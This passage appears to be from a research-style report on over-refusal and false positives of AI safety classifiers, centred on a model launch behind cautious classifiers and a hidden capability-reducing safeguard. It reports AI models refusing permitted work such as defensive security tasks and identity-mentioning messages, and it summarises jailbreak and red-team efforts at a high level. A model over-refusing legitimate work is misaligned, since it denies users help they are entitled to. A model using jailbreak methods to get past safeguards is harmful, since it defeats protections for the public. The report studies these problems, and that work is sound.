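Refusal training can cause the same kind of error. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a programming question that an overcautious model may refuse. But alarming words explain only some of the mistakes. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025), GPT-4o judged whether harmless comments were toxic. It was wrong more often when comments contained offensive terms, but about half of the comments it wrongly flagged contained none.

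### Topics and formats close to a prohibited one

The chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26.05% of the graduate-level ones in GPQA. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of protection. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the classifiers lacked the chemistry knowledge to tell difficult questions from dangerous ones.

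Other harmless requests break a rule that the developer has deliberately made too broad. The input classifier's instructions are to flag any attempt to teach the chat model a cipher or a new language, whatever the coded text says. A parent who invents a secret alphabet for a treasure hunt and asks Claude to write clues in it would break that rule, so blocking the request would be correct under the policy.

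Specialized jailbreak detectors can also flag harmless requests because of their form. Waibl and colleagues wrapped harmless requests in typical jailbreak formats, such as encoded text, role-play and claims of authority. Across this and other sets of harmless prompts in suspicious formats, the median specialized detector flagged 50.4%, while the median chat model used as a classifier flagged 14.2%. Lakera Guard, which caught the most attacks, flagged 81.9% of them. The best content classifiers flagged under 1% of plainly worded harmless prompts.

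### Earlier messages and hidden instructions

The classifier misjudged the mathematics question because it had too little context. A classifier can also block a harmless message because of something elsewhere in the conversation. Anthropic's 2025 input classifier reads every turn and the system prompt, which contains the deployer's instructions and is usually hidden from the user. It flags the conversation if any part of it breaks the rules.

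Suppose a student asks how nerve agents affect the body, a classifier blocks the question, and the student then asks for a lasagne recipe. If the first question is still in the conversation, the classifier may block the recipe too. Anthropic's developer guide *Streaming refusals* warns that refusals will continue unless developers remove or change the refused turn.

### The safety margin

Anthropic also blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless. Its account of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards distinguishes between benign, ambiguous and harmful requests. Looking for vulnerabilities in software counts as ambiguous, because both defenders and attackers do it, while building a chain of exploits counts as harmful. The classifiers are meant to block both kinds, plus a safety margin of requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful, so a request has to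 look very clearly safe to get an answer.

The margin helps because classifiers misjudge some requests. If they started blocking only where ambiguous requests begin, a harmful request that looked slightly safer than it was could get through. The margin also makes weak jailbreaks less useful, because they mostly get answers to requests inside it, which are unlikely to be dangerous. More serious jailbreaks get past the whole margin. Anthropic classed the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June 2026 as weak.

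A simple cost calculation shows why a developer might accept so many wrong blocks. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the cost of answering a harmful request, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × B, which means:

block if p > B ÷ (B + M)

If answering one harmful request (M) is 999 times as bad as blocking one harmless request (B), the developer should block anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. That includes a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. The ratio is invented, and nobody can measure M precisely for a biological weapon. But the formula suggests that the margin should grow as models become more dangerous, because M rises, and when blocked users get an answer from another model, because B falls.

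Anthropic's choices fit this pattern. It gave Fable 5 a much larger cybersecurity margin than it had given any earlier model, and launched it with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic believed the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while it improved the classifiers. The revised biology classifier later blocked far fewer harmless questions, so part of the original margin had compensated for a classifier that couldn't yet distinguish harmless questions from harmful ones.

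Users can't tell whether a given block was deliberate caution or an ordinary mistake, and a developer could describe almost any false positive as part of its safety margin. OpenAI's *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* gives a similar explanation for its moderation system's mistakes, though without describing a margin: reducing the risk of missing harmful text can lead to false positives.

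### How researchers measure over-refusal

Researchers call it over-refusal when a trained model refuses a harmless request. Testing only harmful prompts can't detect this, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Two benchmarks from 2024 test for over-refusal. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure. For example, a pair might ask how to kill a computer process and how to kill a person. OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, contains harmless prompts that look like harmful instructions.

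In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models on these and two other benchmarks. The table gives their OR-Bench results for five of the models.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
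| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts was almost uncorrelated with the rate of giving unsafe answers to harmful ones (r = −0.032). Airavata, for example, refused two in five harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Lowering a single classifier's threshold reliably reduces misses and adds false positives, but refusal training differs between models in too many ways for the same trade-off to hold across them. Most of these models are small and well behind today's frontier, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

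Researchers now use the same benchmarks for guard models. *PGuard* (Alibaba AAIG, 2026) describes a classifier that works from the chat model's activations. One version wrongly blocked an average of 6.12% of the prompts in XSTest and OR-Bench, and other versions blocked 13.63% to 15.35%. On harmless text from more ordinary sources, including WildChat, the averages were 3.69% to 5.05%. Guard models also differ in which error they make more often. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models and found that Llama Guard 2 and the ShieldGemma models wrongly blocked safe content at a much higher rate than they missed unsafe content.

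How often a classifier flags harmless prompts can depend heavily on which prompts are tested. Qwen3Guard, at its strict setting, flagged none of the 300 clearly harmless prompts in the test by Waibl and colleagues. At the same setting, it flagged more of the ordinary prompts in the *PGuard* test than PGuard, which flagged 3.69%. Some of Qwen3Guard's flags may have been right, since it is hard to remove all harmful content from real conversations. Developers can also tune a classifier to a benchmark. Sharma and colleagues used OR-Bench to choose their thresholds, so a low rate on that benchmark would partly reflect the limit they had set.

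### What a user can do about a wrong block

The remedies for a wrong block depend on which safeguard caused it. The evidence for these differences is uneven.

| | Classifier block | Model refusal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does stating a purpose help? | Sometimes, if context was missing | It may make things worse | Measured for models, inferred for classifiers from their design and one user's report |
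| Does the user get an explanation or a partial answer? | Not from Anthropic's API, apart from text already written | Possible | Documented for the API, inferred for models |
| Does a retry help? | Rarely, if the input caused the block | Possibly | Measured for content classifiers, inferred for models |
| Does the block persist? | Yes, while the refused turn remains | The user can clarify in the next message | Documented for the API, inferred for models |

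The best evidence on how stating a purpose affects refusals comes from cybersecurity. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts that students wrote while defending computer systems in a US competition. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them on average, counting vague answers as refusals. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorized, for example by writing that they were on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest.

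When the researchers removed the authorization statements from the prompts, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the statements themselves, rather than from students mentioning authorization mainly when a task sounded dangerous. Models may refuse these prompts more often because attackers often make the same claim. The percentages imply that only about 140 prompts contained such a statement, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and newer models may respond differently.

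Whether added context helps a harmless request pass a classifier depends on why it was blocked. Context resolved the confusion over "elimination", but a biologist's job title shouldn't matter to a classifier whose rules cover virology regardless of who asks. Anthropic offers such users a separate access programme. A long justification could even make a jailbreak detector more likely to block the request, since claims of authority are among the formats it is meant to detect.

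When a classifier blocks an answer, Anthropic's API doesn't explain why. It sends the developer a refusal signal and any text the model had already written, and the developer has to write the message for the user. A chat model can explain its refusal or answer the safe part of a question, but it may not do this well. When asked for help with a website about debatable content and free speech, Llama-3-8B replied only that it couldn't create one and offered to help with something else.

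A filter, rather than the chat model's own judgement, may also cause some partial answers. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) asked several assistants harmless questions whose answers should contain numbers, such as one about the strength of steel. ChatGPT failed on more than half. Its images were often correct while the text beside them lacked the details, so the researchers suspected that a filter had removed those details after the model wrote the answer, though this is a guess made from outside the system.

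Resending the same request is unlikely to change an input classifier's decision. Waibl and colleagues repeated their content-moderation tests five times and found little variation. An output classifier may decide differently on a second attempt because the chat model may write a different answer. The model can also refuse on one attempt and comply on another, but Al Hasan and Biswas couldn't measure this because they had the models always choose the most likely token.

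### Why published rates can't be compared directly

In the chemistry test at the start of this section, the model refused 3.6% of the queries and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, leaving 7.0% unanswered. Any of these three could be reported as the headline figure. Other published figures differ even more in what they measure.

| Figure | What it is a share of | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
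| 0.38% | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, 2025 | Refusals added by the classifiers |
| 0.05% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 queries over a month | All flags, right or wrong |
| 26.05% | GPQA chemistry questions | Wrong flags only |
| 4.7% | Harmless questions in the BioTIER biology test | Wrong refusals by GPT-6 Astra and its safeguards together |

The 0.05% and 0.38% figures that Cunningham and colleagues compare as evidence of improvement measure different things. The 0.05% is a share of queries and includes correct flags, while the 0.38% is a share of conversations and counts only the increase over an unguarded model. The constitution's rules also affect the false-positive rate. A version that Sharma and colleagues built with similar methods but a different constitution had a rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic.

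Rates per session look much higher than rates per request. Suppose that 5% of sessions trigger a classifier at least once and that every session has 20 requests. If each request has the same independent chance p of triggering it, then:

1 − (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.95^(1/20) ≈ 0.26%

A developer could truthfully report a block rate of either 5% per session or 0.26% per request. In practice, blocks are unlikely to be independent, since people who ask one question about toxins tend to ask several, and a refused turn can cause further refusals. If the classifier blocked half of the requests in each affected session, the rate per request would be 2.5%, almost ten times as high, while the rate per session would still be 5%.

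An average over all traffic can also hide large effects on a few users. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that Fable 5's restrictions on building competing AI models would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations each sent as much traffic as the average organization, the restrictions would affect at least 30% of their requests.

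### Who gets blocked by mistake

Mistaken blocks mostly affect people whose ordinary work is close to a prohibited subject. In August 2026, Anthropic expected its revised biology classifier to allow more clinical tasks and more questions about symptoms and lab results, which implies that the classifier had been blocking some patients and clinicians. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered it, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic doesn't count most of these blocks as errors, because it intends to block dual-use research.

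The most detailed evidence on security staff concerns trained models. In the student competition, the models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. Attackers can switch to a model without refusal training, but defenders may be limited to tools their employer has approved. Classifiers also affect programmers, and the one Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June 2026 flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

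Deployers in sensitive fields have the same problem. Bell had already loosened Azure's filter to block only high-risk content, and expected normal prompts to be about the subjects that the filter covers. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, Mujtaba (2026) reports refusals of ordinary requests, such as booking a medical appointment, even with the violence and self-harm filters at their most lenient standard setting. Moving the service to another Azure region apparently solved the problem, but nobody in the thread established whether a filter or the model had refused the requests.

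Trained models can also refuse people for mentioning who they are. Llama-3-8B refused to answer a message from someone who was proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latinos.

The evidence on language is much thinner. Besides the Portuguese message about the time clock, there is a thread on Microsoft's support site, *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, in which a user reports that the filter blocked harmless phrases significantly more often in French than in English. Both are individual complaints, and neither gives an error rate for a language. Measuring one would require sending the same harmless requests in each language, with fluent speakers checking that the translations hadn't introduced a second meaning.

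## What happened when Claude Fable 5 launched behind deliberately cautious classifiers?

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with several new classifiers, while Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of vetted organizations that defend important software. Anthropic had restricted an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, to such organizations since April because of its hacking ability. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that it knew would catch harmless requests, and planned to narrow them later, rather than delay the release.

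### One model, two products

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists three areas the new classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier fired, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Earlier classifiers had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Fable 5's classifiers blocked most questions about biology and chemistry, because Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking the narrow set was enough. In one test, Mythos-class models beat specialized protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful in gene therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

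Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so comparing them helps separate the model's own dispositions from the effects of the product built around it. If the two behave differently on the same test, the cause should be the classifiers, the fallback or some other part of the product. Behaviour they share comes from the model and its training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports several tests of both, with Opus 4.8 for comparison. All figures are percentages.

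| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Pro) | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld-Verified) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| Harmful requests answered harmlessly | 97.09 | 96.94 | 97.46 |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

The last two rows cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. In those rows, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ by less than the margin of error, so the new classifiers made no measurable difference, and the model's training accounts for nearly all of the harmless behaviour. Most of those policy areas are presumably outside the few subjects the classifiers cover.

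The cybersecurity results were the opposite. In ExploitBench, a model has to build working attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 gained full control in more than half of the 41 test cases, so its refusal training did little to stop it. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns, so they provided almost all of the public's protection against this kind of request.

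The separation isn't perfect, because a blocked request brings in a third model. Anthropic expects Fable 5's overall behaviour to be a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's. On Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a classifier, and Opus 4.8 finished them. If the remaining attempts went as well as they would have for Mythos 5, the gap of 3.7 points between the two products comes entirely from the switched attempts:

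3.7 ÷ 0.209 ≈ 17.7

Each switch would then have lowered the chance of success by about 18 percentage points, even though Opus 4.8 trails Mythos 5 by only 5.3 points on the benchmark overall. Opus 4.8 may be especially weak at the blocked tasks, or it may have struggled to take over halfway through. The benchmark has only 89 different tasks, so some of the difference could also be chance.

### What "less than 5% of sessions" counts

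At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session counts once if any safeguard fires, whether or not the request was harmful, so the figure is not a false-positive rate. Anthropic did not say how many flagged sessions were harmless. Most probably were, since the biology classifier covered most of the subject and few people who ask about biology are trying to make a weapon.

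The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. Someone using Fable 5 for tasks like those in Terminal-Bench could expect a fallback in about one task in five. Anthropic published no Fable 5 result for ProgramBench, a benchmark in which a model reconstructs a program from its compiled version, because the cyber classifiers block that kind of task. But on SWE-bench Pro, which consists of changes to real software projects, Fable 5 scored almost the same as Mythos 5.

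The low refusal rate in the table is consistent with these figures. Anthropic ran that test with Fable 5's fallback switched on, so a harmless question that Opus 4.8 answered presumably didn't count as refused. The system could therefore refuse one harmless question in 10,000 and still send many more to the weaker model.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* gives one of the clearest first-hand reports of a block. The day after the launch, its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to Opus 4.8. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 was answering the question normally. Anthropic had set most biology questions to fall back to Opus 4.8, so the first response may have followed the launch policy exactly, though that would matter little to a student who needed the answer for homework.

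Fable 5 was harder to misuse than its predecessors. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could split a harmful task into smaller pieces and go back a step whenever a classifier blocked it. The attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short hacking tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, but Fable 5 completed only 5%. Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack a version of Opus 4.8 with nearly the same classifiers. In about 100,000 attempts, they found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, but no universal jailbreak. However, they couldn't automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, as a real attacker might.

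The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got further. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about hacking. After roughly two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a longer attack, but they could not reliably complete the attack. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

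### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that users were not meant to notice. It applied to requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialized chips. According to the original system card, which Willison quotes, Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively. The card says Anthropic could do this by altering the prompt, adding "steering vectors" to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, or applying a small set of extra weights trained for the purpose. The answers still came from Fable 5, although later accounts often describe the safeguard as a silent switch to a weaker model.

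Early prototypes of the safeguard, which changes the model while it works, caused repeated reasoning failures. Anthropic also tracked signs of apparent distress in the model as a possible welfare problem, and reports that the launched version did not increase these signs.

Reports differ on how many requests the safeguard affected. Noqta's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Fable 5's Hidden Safeguards After Developer Backlash* (2026) gives 0.05% of tasks and cites Fortune as its source, but Fortune (2026) gives 0.03% of traffic, as does the passage Willison copied from the original system card. The 0.05% is therefore almost certainly an error. The 0.03% was Anthropic's estimate of all the traffic the safeguard would affect, correctly or not, so neither figure is a false-positive rate. Anthropic removed the estimate when it revised the card.

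The disclosure was easy to miss because it appeared on page 13 of a 319-page document, and the launch announcement described only the three visible safeguards. The announcement said that in sessions with no fallback, Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. That was wrong for anyone affected by the hidden safeguard, because that safeguard never triggered a fallback.

Researchers objected at once. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called the secrecy "shockingly hostile". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict its model, and considered the visible filters frustrating but consistent. But he objected to the model becoming less capable without notice, because he could no longer trust it in his own field. He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier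 to move such requests to a weaker model. Others worried that academics wouldn't be able to measure Fable 5's abilities properly.

Anthropic had said it imposed the restriction because it feared speeding up other developers whose models might be as dangerous as its own but less well protected. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, replied in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that the company with the best model should then stop using it for frontier AI work and let everyone else have it. He objects to the restriction itself, so making the restriction visible does not address his argument.

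Anthropic's defence of secrecy, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, was more technical. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust enough takes time. It also said that an invisible safeguard can have a narrower target and cause very few false positives. This reasoning is sound within limits. An attacker who sees a notice learns which wordings trigger the classifier and can keep rewording the request until the notice disappears. To compensate, the developer has to block a wider range of requests.

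But users can't report a hidden safeguard's false positives if they don't know about them, and outsiders can't check the claim that there are few. Anyone who gets a poor answer about machine learning can't tell whether the model was weak or Anthropic had weakened it, even if the request wasn't in the affected 0.03%. Noqta repeats complaints that the hidden safeguard was triggered by the word "Hello" and by an immunologist's use of "cancer". The reports suggest that these users saw a fallback notice. If so, the visible classifiers must have blocked the requests.

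Late on June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, much as Lambert had suggested. It revised the system card on June 11 but kept the restriction. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it, and *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares the restriction to Microsoft forbidding people to write competing software on Windows.

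### The suspension and a stricter cyber classifier

The next dispute concerned a jailbreak found by researchers at Amazon, which got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, after learning of the researchers' report, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

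Anthropic considered the finding minor. It said that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The jailbreak had reached the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks as a precaution, but not the abilities that make Fable 5 dangerous.

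A jailbreak that only gets Fable 5 to find flaws may give an attacker little that a weaker model couldn't provide. In the system card's test of reproducing a known vulnerability from a description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. The gap was much larger in a test on the Firefox browser, where Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Falling back to Opus 4.8 therefore seems to prevent far more harm from developing exploits than from finding vulnerabilities.

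*AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization, is more critical. Anthropic had decided that the model was too dangerous to release without safeguards. The newsletter argues that if people can easily get past those safeguards, the public version could also threaten national security. Anthropic's tests show that this jailbreak was weak, but they don't rule out a stronger one, and the UK testers had already made some progress towards one.

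To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government and trained the additional classifier described earlier. It blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, not to harmful requests in general. If Anthropic's assessment of the jailbreak is right, programmers had to put up with more wrong blocks to stop something that gave attackers no new ability, though the government evidently considered it more dangerous than Anthropic did.

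Testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic, whose product they were testing, says they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but it does not give the data behind that verdict. The Center for AI Safety mentions reports that officials had told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, which would make the verdict hard to check. The system card presents the UK institute's findings in the institute's own words and in more detail, and they are more mixed.

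The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Part of the trouble had been that nobody had an agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed a scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
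- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first point of the scale. A developer and a government may still disagree about the scores, but they would know which point they disagreed on.

### Fewer biology fallbacks

The biology classifier was the broadest of the three, and Anthropic replaced it with a retrained version on August 7. Experts inside and outside the company had advised on the new constitution. In Anthropic's own testing, the retrained version reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. By then, blocked requests went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, the older model that had answered them in June.

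The 85% reduction covers all biology fallbacks, not only mistaken ones. On the same traffic, 1,000 fallbacks under the old classifier would become about 150 under the new one, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of the other 850 requests would be harmless. Raising the old classifier's threshold would also have reduced fallbacks, so the percentage alone doesn't show that the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. The better evidence is that Anthropic changed the rules and then checked that the classifier still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research, though it published no recall figure from that check.

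The improvement also can't be applied to the launch figure of 5% of sessions, because that figure covered all the visible classifiers. Anthropic hasn't published each classifier's share of the affected sessions. If biology had accounted for half of them, an 85% cut would have reduced the total from 5% to about 2.9%, and if it had accounted for a tenth, to only about 4.6%. Both calculations assume that each affected session triggered only one kind of classifier.

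Some of the remaining blocks will be hard to remove by improving the classifier. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from work on components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. A request from someone doing this kind of work may look the same as one from someone planning harm, however good the classifier is at biology.

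### Charging for blocked requests

In September, Anthropic's billing rules gave some indirect evidence of which classifiers were working well. Anthropic charges for requests blocked before any output only in areas where it measures few false positives. Those areas include biology and competing AI models but not cybersecurity.

This is a striking change for biology, because in June the classifier blocked almost every question on the subject. The rewritten constitution probably explains much of it. But Anthropic blocks dual-use research on purpose, so a virologist whose legitimate work triggers the classifier every day may add nothing to the count of false positives. "Low volumes" can also mean that few people ask about a subject. A classifier that wrongly blocks half of all harmless requests will still produce few false positives if it receives only a handful of requests.

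The free category is also consistent with this history. The classifier that Anthropic added to end the suspension had increased mistaken blocks during coding, and Anthropic would have struggled to justify charging programmers for them.

The result in the category for competing AI models is more surprising. In June, Anthropic argued that a visible safeguard there would be harder to target narrowly than a hidden one, yet three months after making the safeguard visible, it reported few false positives. Its engineers may have solved the problem with more time, or so few people may make such requests that even a broad classifier rarely errs.

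Anthropic also wants the charge to disrupt large-scale attempts to bypass its safeguards, but it is a mild deterrent for short prompts. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked 500-token question costs half a cent, so an attacker could send 10,000 of them for $50. A biologist who submits 200,000 tokens of research papers would pay $2 for a single block, then pay again if another model answers. Anthropic says it may change which categories it charges for as its measurements change.

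### Access for verified users

People whose ordinary work falls inside a blocked subject need something other than a more precise classifier, so Anthropic checks who they are and relaxes some of the safeguards for them. Mythos 5 was the first case for this model. Organizations in Project Glasswing, a programme for companies and institutions that secure widely used software, received it without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic pointed other professionals to Opus 4.8 for security work that Fable 5 blocks, with access through its Cyber Verification Program.

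For biology, Anthropic announced at launch that a small number of researchers would get a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still in place. It has since introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers life sciences professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Because the classifiers are separate from the model, Anthropic can give a hospital and a security firm different permissions without training a different model for each.

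Under this arrangement, access to the strongest abilities depends on Anthropic's approval, and during the suspension it also depended on the government's. On June 26, officials let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations, while its other partners, including those abroad, had to wait. Verification also helps only people who can show what they do. A student or independent researcher with the same question as a pharmaceutical company may have no institution to vouch for them.

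Anthropic kept the two-product design for its next release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes two versions of one model, with the additional biology and cybersecurity safeguards on the version for general use.

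## How can an outsider tell whether a classifier or the model refused?

The best evidence is in the API, the interface a deployer's software uses to communicate with the model. When a classifier stops a request, most services return a code that marks the block, while a model refusal normally arrives as ordinary text. People using a chat app don't see these codes, so they must rely on weaker evidence, such as text that disappears from the screen.

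### Codes that mark a block

| Service | When a filter stops the prompt | When a filter stops the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | Error 400 with the code `content_filter` | Finish reason `content_filter` |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | A block reason, such as `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` | Finish reason `SAFETY`, `SPII`, `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` or `RECITATION` |
| Claude | Stop reason `refusal`, with no text | Stop reason `refusal`, sometimes after partial text |
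| OpenAI | An error, such as `invalid_prompt` or `cyber_policy` | `content_filter` as the finish reason or the reason for an incomplete response, or an error partway through |

Azure reports a blocked prompt as a failure, using error 400, the web's standard code for a bad request, while Anthropic reports a block as a successful response. A researcher who discards failed requests would therefore lose Azure's blocked prompts but keep Claude's, and a deployer who monitors only errors would miss blocks on Claude.

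Google uses separate codes for different filters. `SAFETY` means a filter the deployer can adjust stopped the answer, while `SPII` (sensitive personal data) and `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` (usually child sexual abuse material) come from fixed filters. `OTHER` covers any remaining reason and isn't proof of a safety block. Claude's signal usually includes a policy category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a short explanation, but these don't identify the words that triggered the classifier.

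OpenAI's signals are harder to interpret. Its responses can include a `refusal` field, and OpenAI explains in its guide to structured outputs that this field shows the model refused. But a comment in the sample code on the same page attributes the refusal to the "OpenAI safety system", so the field alone doesn't show which of them refused.

An OpenAI error may also be unrelated to the current request. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, `cyber_policy` can mean that OpenAI has temporarily withdrawn access because of earlier suspicious activity. If a deployer doesn't give each end user a separate identifier, one person's requests can cut off access for the whole organization, so another user could get the error after asking a harmless question.

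OpenAI's responses now include a field that records which cybersecurity access programme applied, so a tester can check whether two users had the same permissions.

### Anthropic's two accounts of a model refusal

Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about whether the stop reason `refusal` always means a classifier block. *Handle streaming refusals* assigns that stop reason to classifiers and lists the model's own refusals as standard text. But *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide Anthropic published on launch day, says both kinds of refusal produce it.

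The first account is probably more current because its sample code uses a later model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it also says Anthropic is still consolidating how it handles refusals around this stop reason, so the behaviour could change.

A count of this stop reason includes only classifier blocks if the first account is right, but also model refusals if the second is. A named category indicates a classifier under either account. A missing category is ambiguous, because Anthropic also leaves the category empty when a block fits none of the named ones. Anyone counting refusals should therefore report three numbers: stops with a category, stops without one, and ordinary answers whose text declines the request.

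### Reading a fallback response

When a deployer has turned on fallback, a blocked request can produce a response that looks like a normal answer. Anthropic gives an example in which a classifier blocks Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 answers instead:

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `model` | Opus 4.8 | The model that produced the returned answer |
| `content`, first item | Fallback marker: from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, category "cyber" | Where one model took over from the other, and why |
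| `content`, second item | "Hi! How can I help you today?" | The answer |
| `stop_reason` | `end_turn` | Opus 4.8 finished normally |
| `usage.iterations`, first entry | Fable 5: 535 input tokens, 0 output tokens | The blocked attempt |
| `usage.iterations`, second entry | Opus 4.8: 412 input tokens, 264 output tokens | The attempt that produced the answer |

The stop reason is `end_turn`, so a program that looks only for `refusal` would miss this block. The token count for the first attempt is zero, which means the classifier fired before Fable 5 had produced any output. If it had fired partway through, the count would be positive. When the deployer isn't streaming the answer, Anthropic leaves out the partial text, and the token count is the only trace of it.

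Later turns are easier to misread. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic can send further messages in the same conversation to the fallback model without trying Fable 5 first. These responses have no fallback marker because no model declined that turn. The record of attempts lists the fallback model but not Fable 5.

Suppose a classifier fires on the third turn of a ten-turn conversation, and Opus 4.8 answers everything from then on. The conversation would have one fallback marker but eight answers from Opus 4.8, so counting markers would understate how much the block affected the user, while counting those answers would overstate how often the classifier fired. If Opus 4.8 declines a request on the seventh turn, that is a model refusal, but not by the model the deployer asked for.

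Bricken and colleagues warn that statistics based on the requested model will be wrong whenever fallback occurs. A benchmark could likewise attribute Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

### Evidence when there is no code

Without a code, an outsider has to infer the cause from behaviour, and each sign has more than one possible explanation.

| Sign | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
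| The app refuses and the API answers | A filter in the app | A system prompt in the app, routing to a different model, or chance |
| The online service refuses and a downloaded copy answers | A filter on the service | A system prompt on the service, or a download that is a different model |
| A downloaded copy refuses too | Refusal training | A system prompt added by the software running the copy |
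| Text disappears mid-answer | A check on the output | A fault in the app or the connection |
| Every refusal has the same wording | A filter's stock message | A model trained to give a stock reply |
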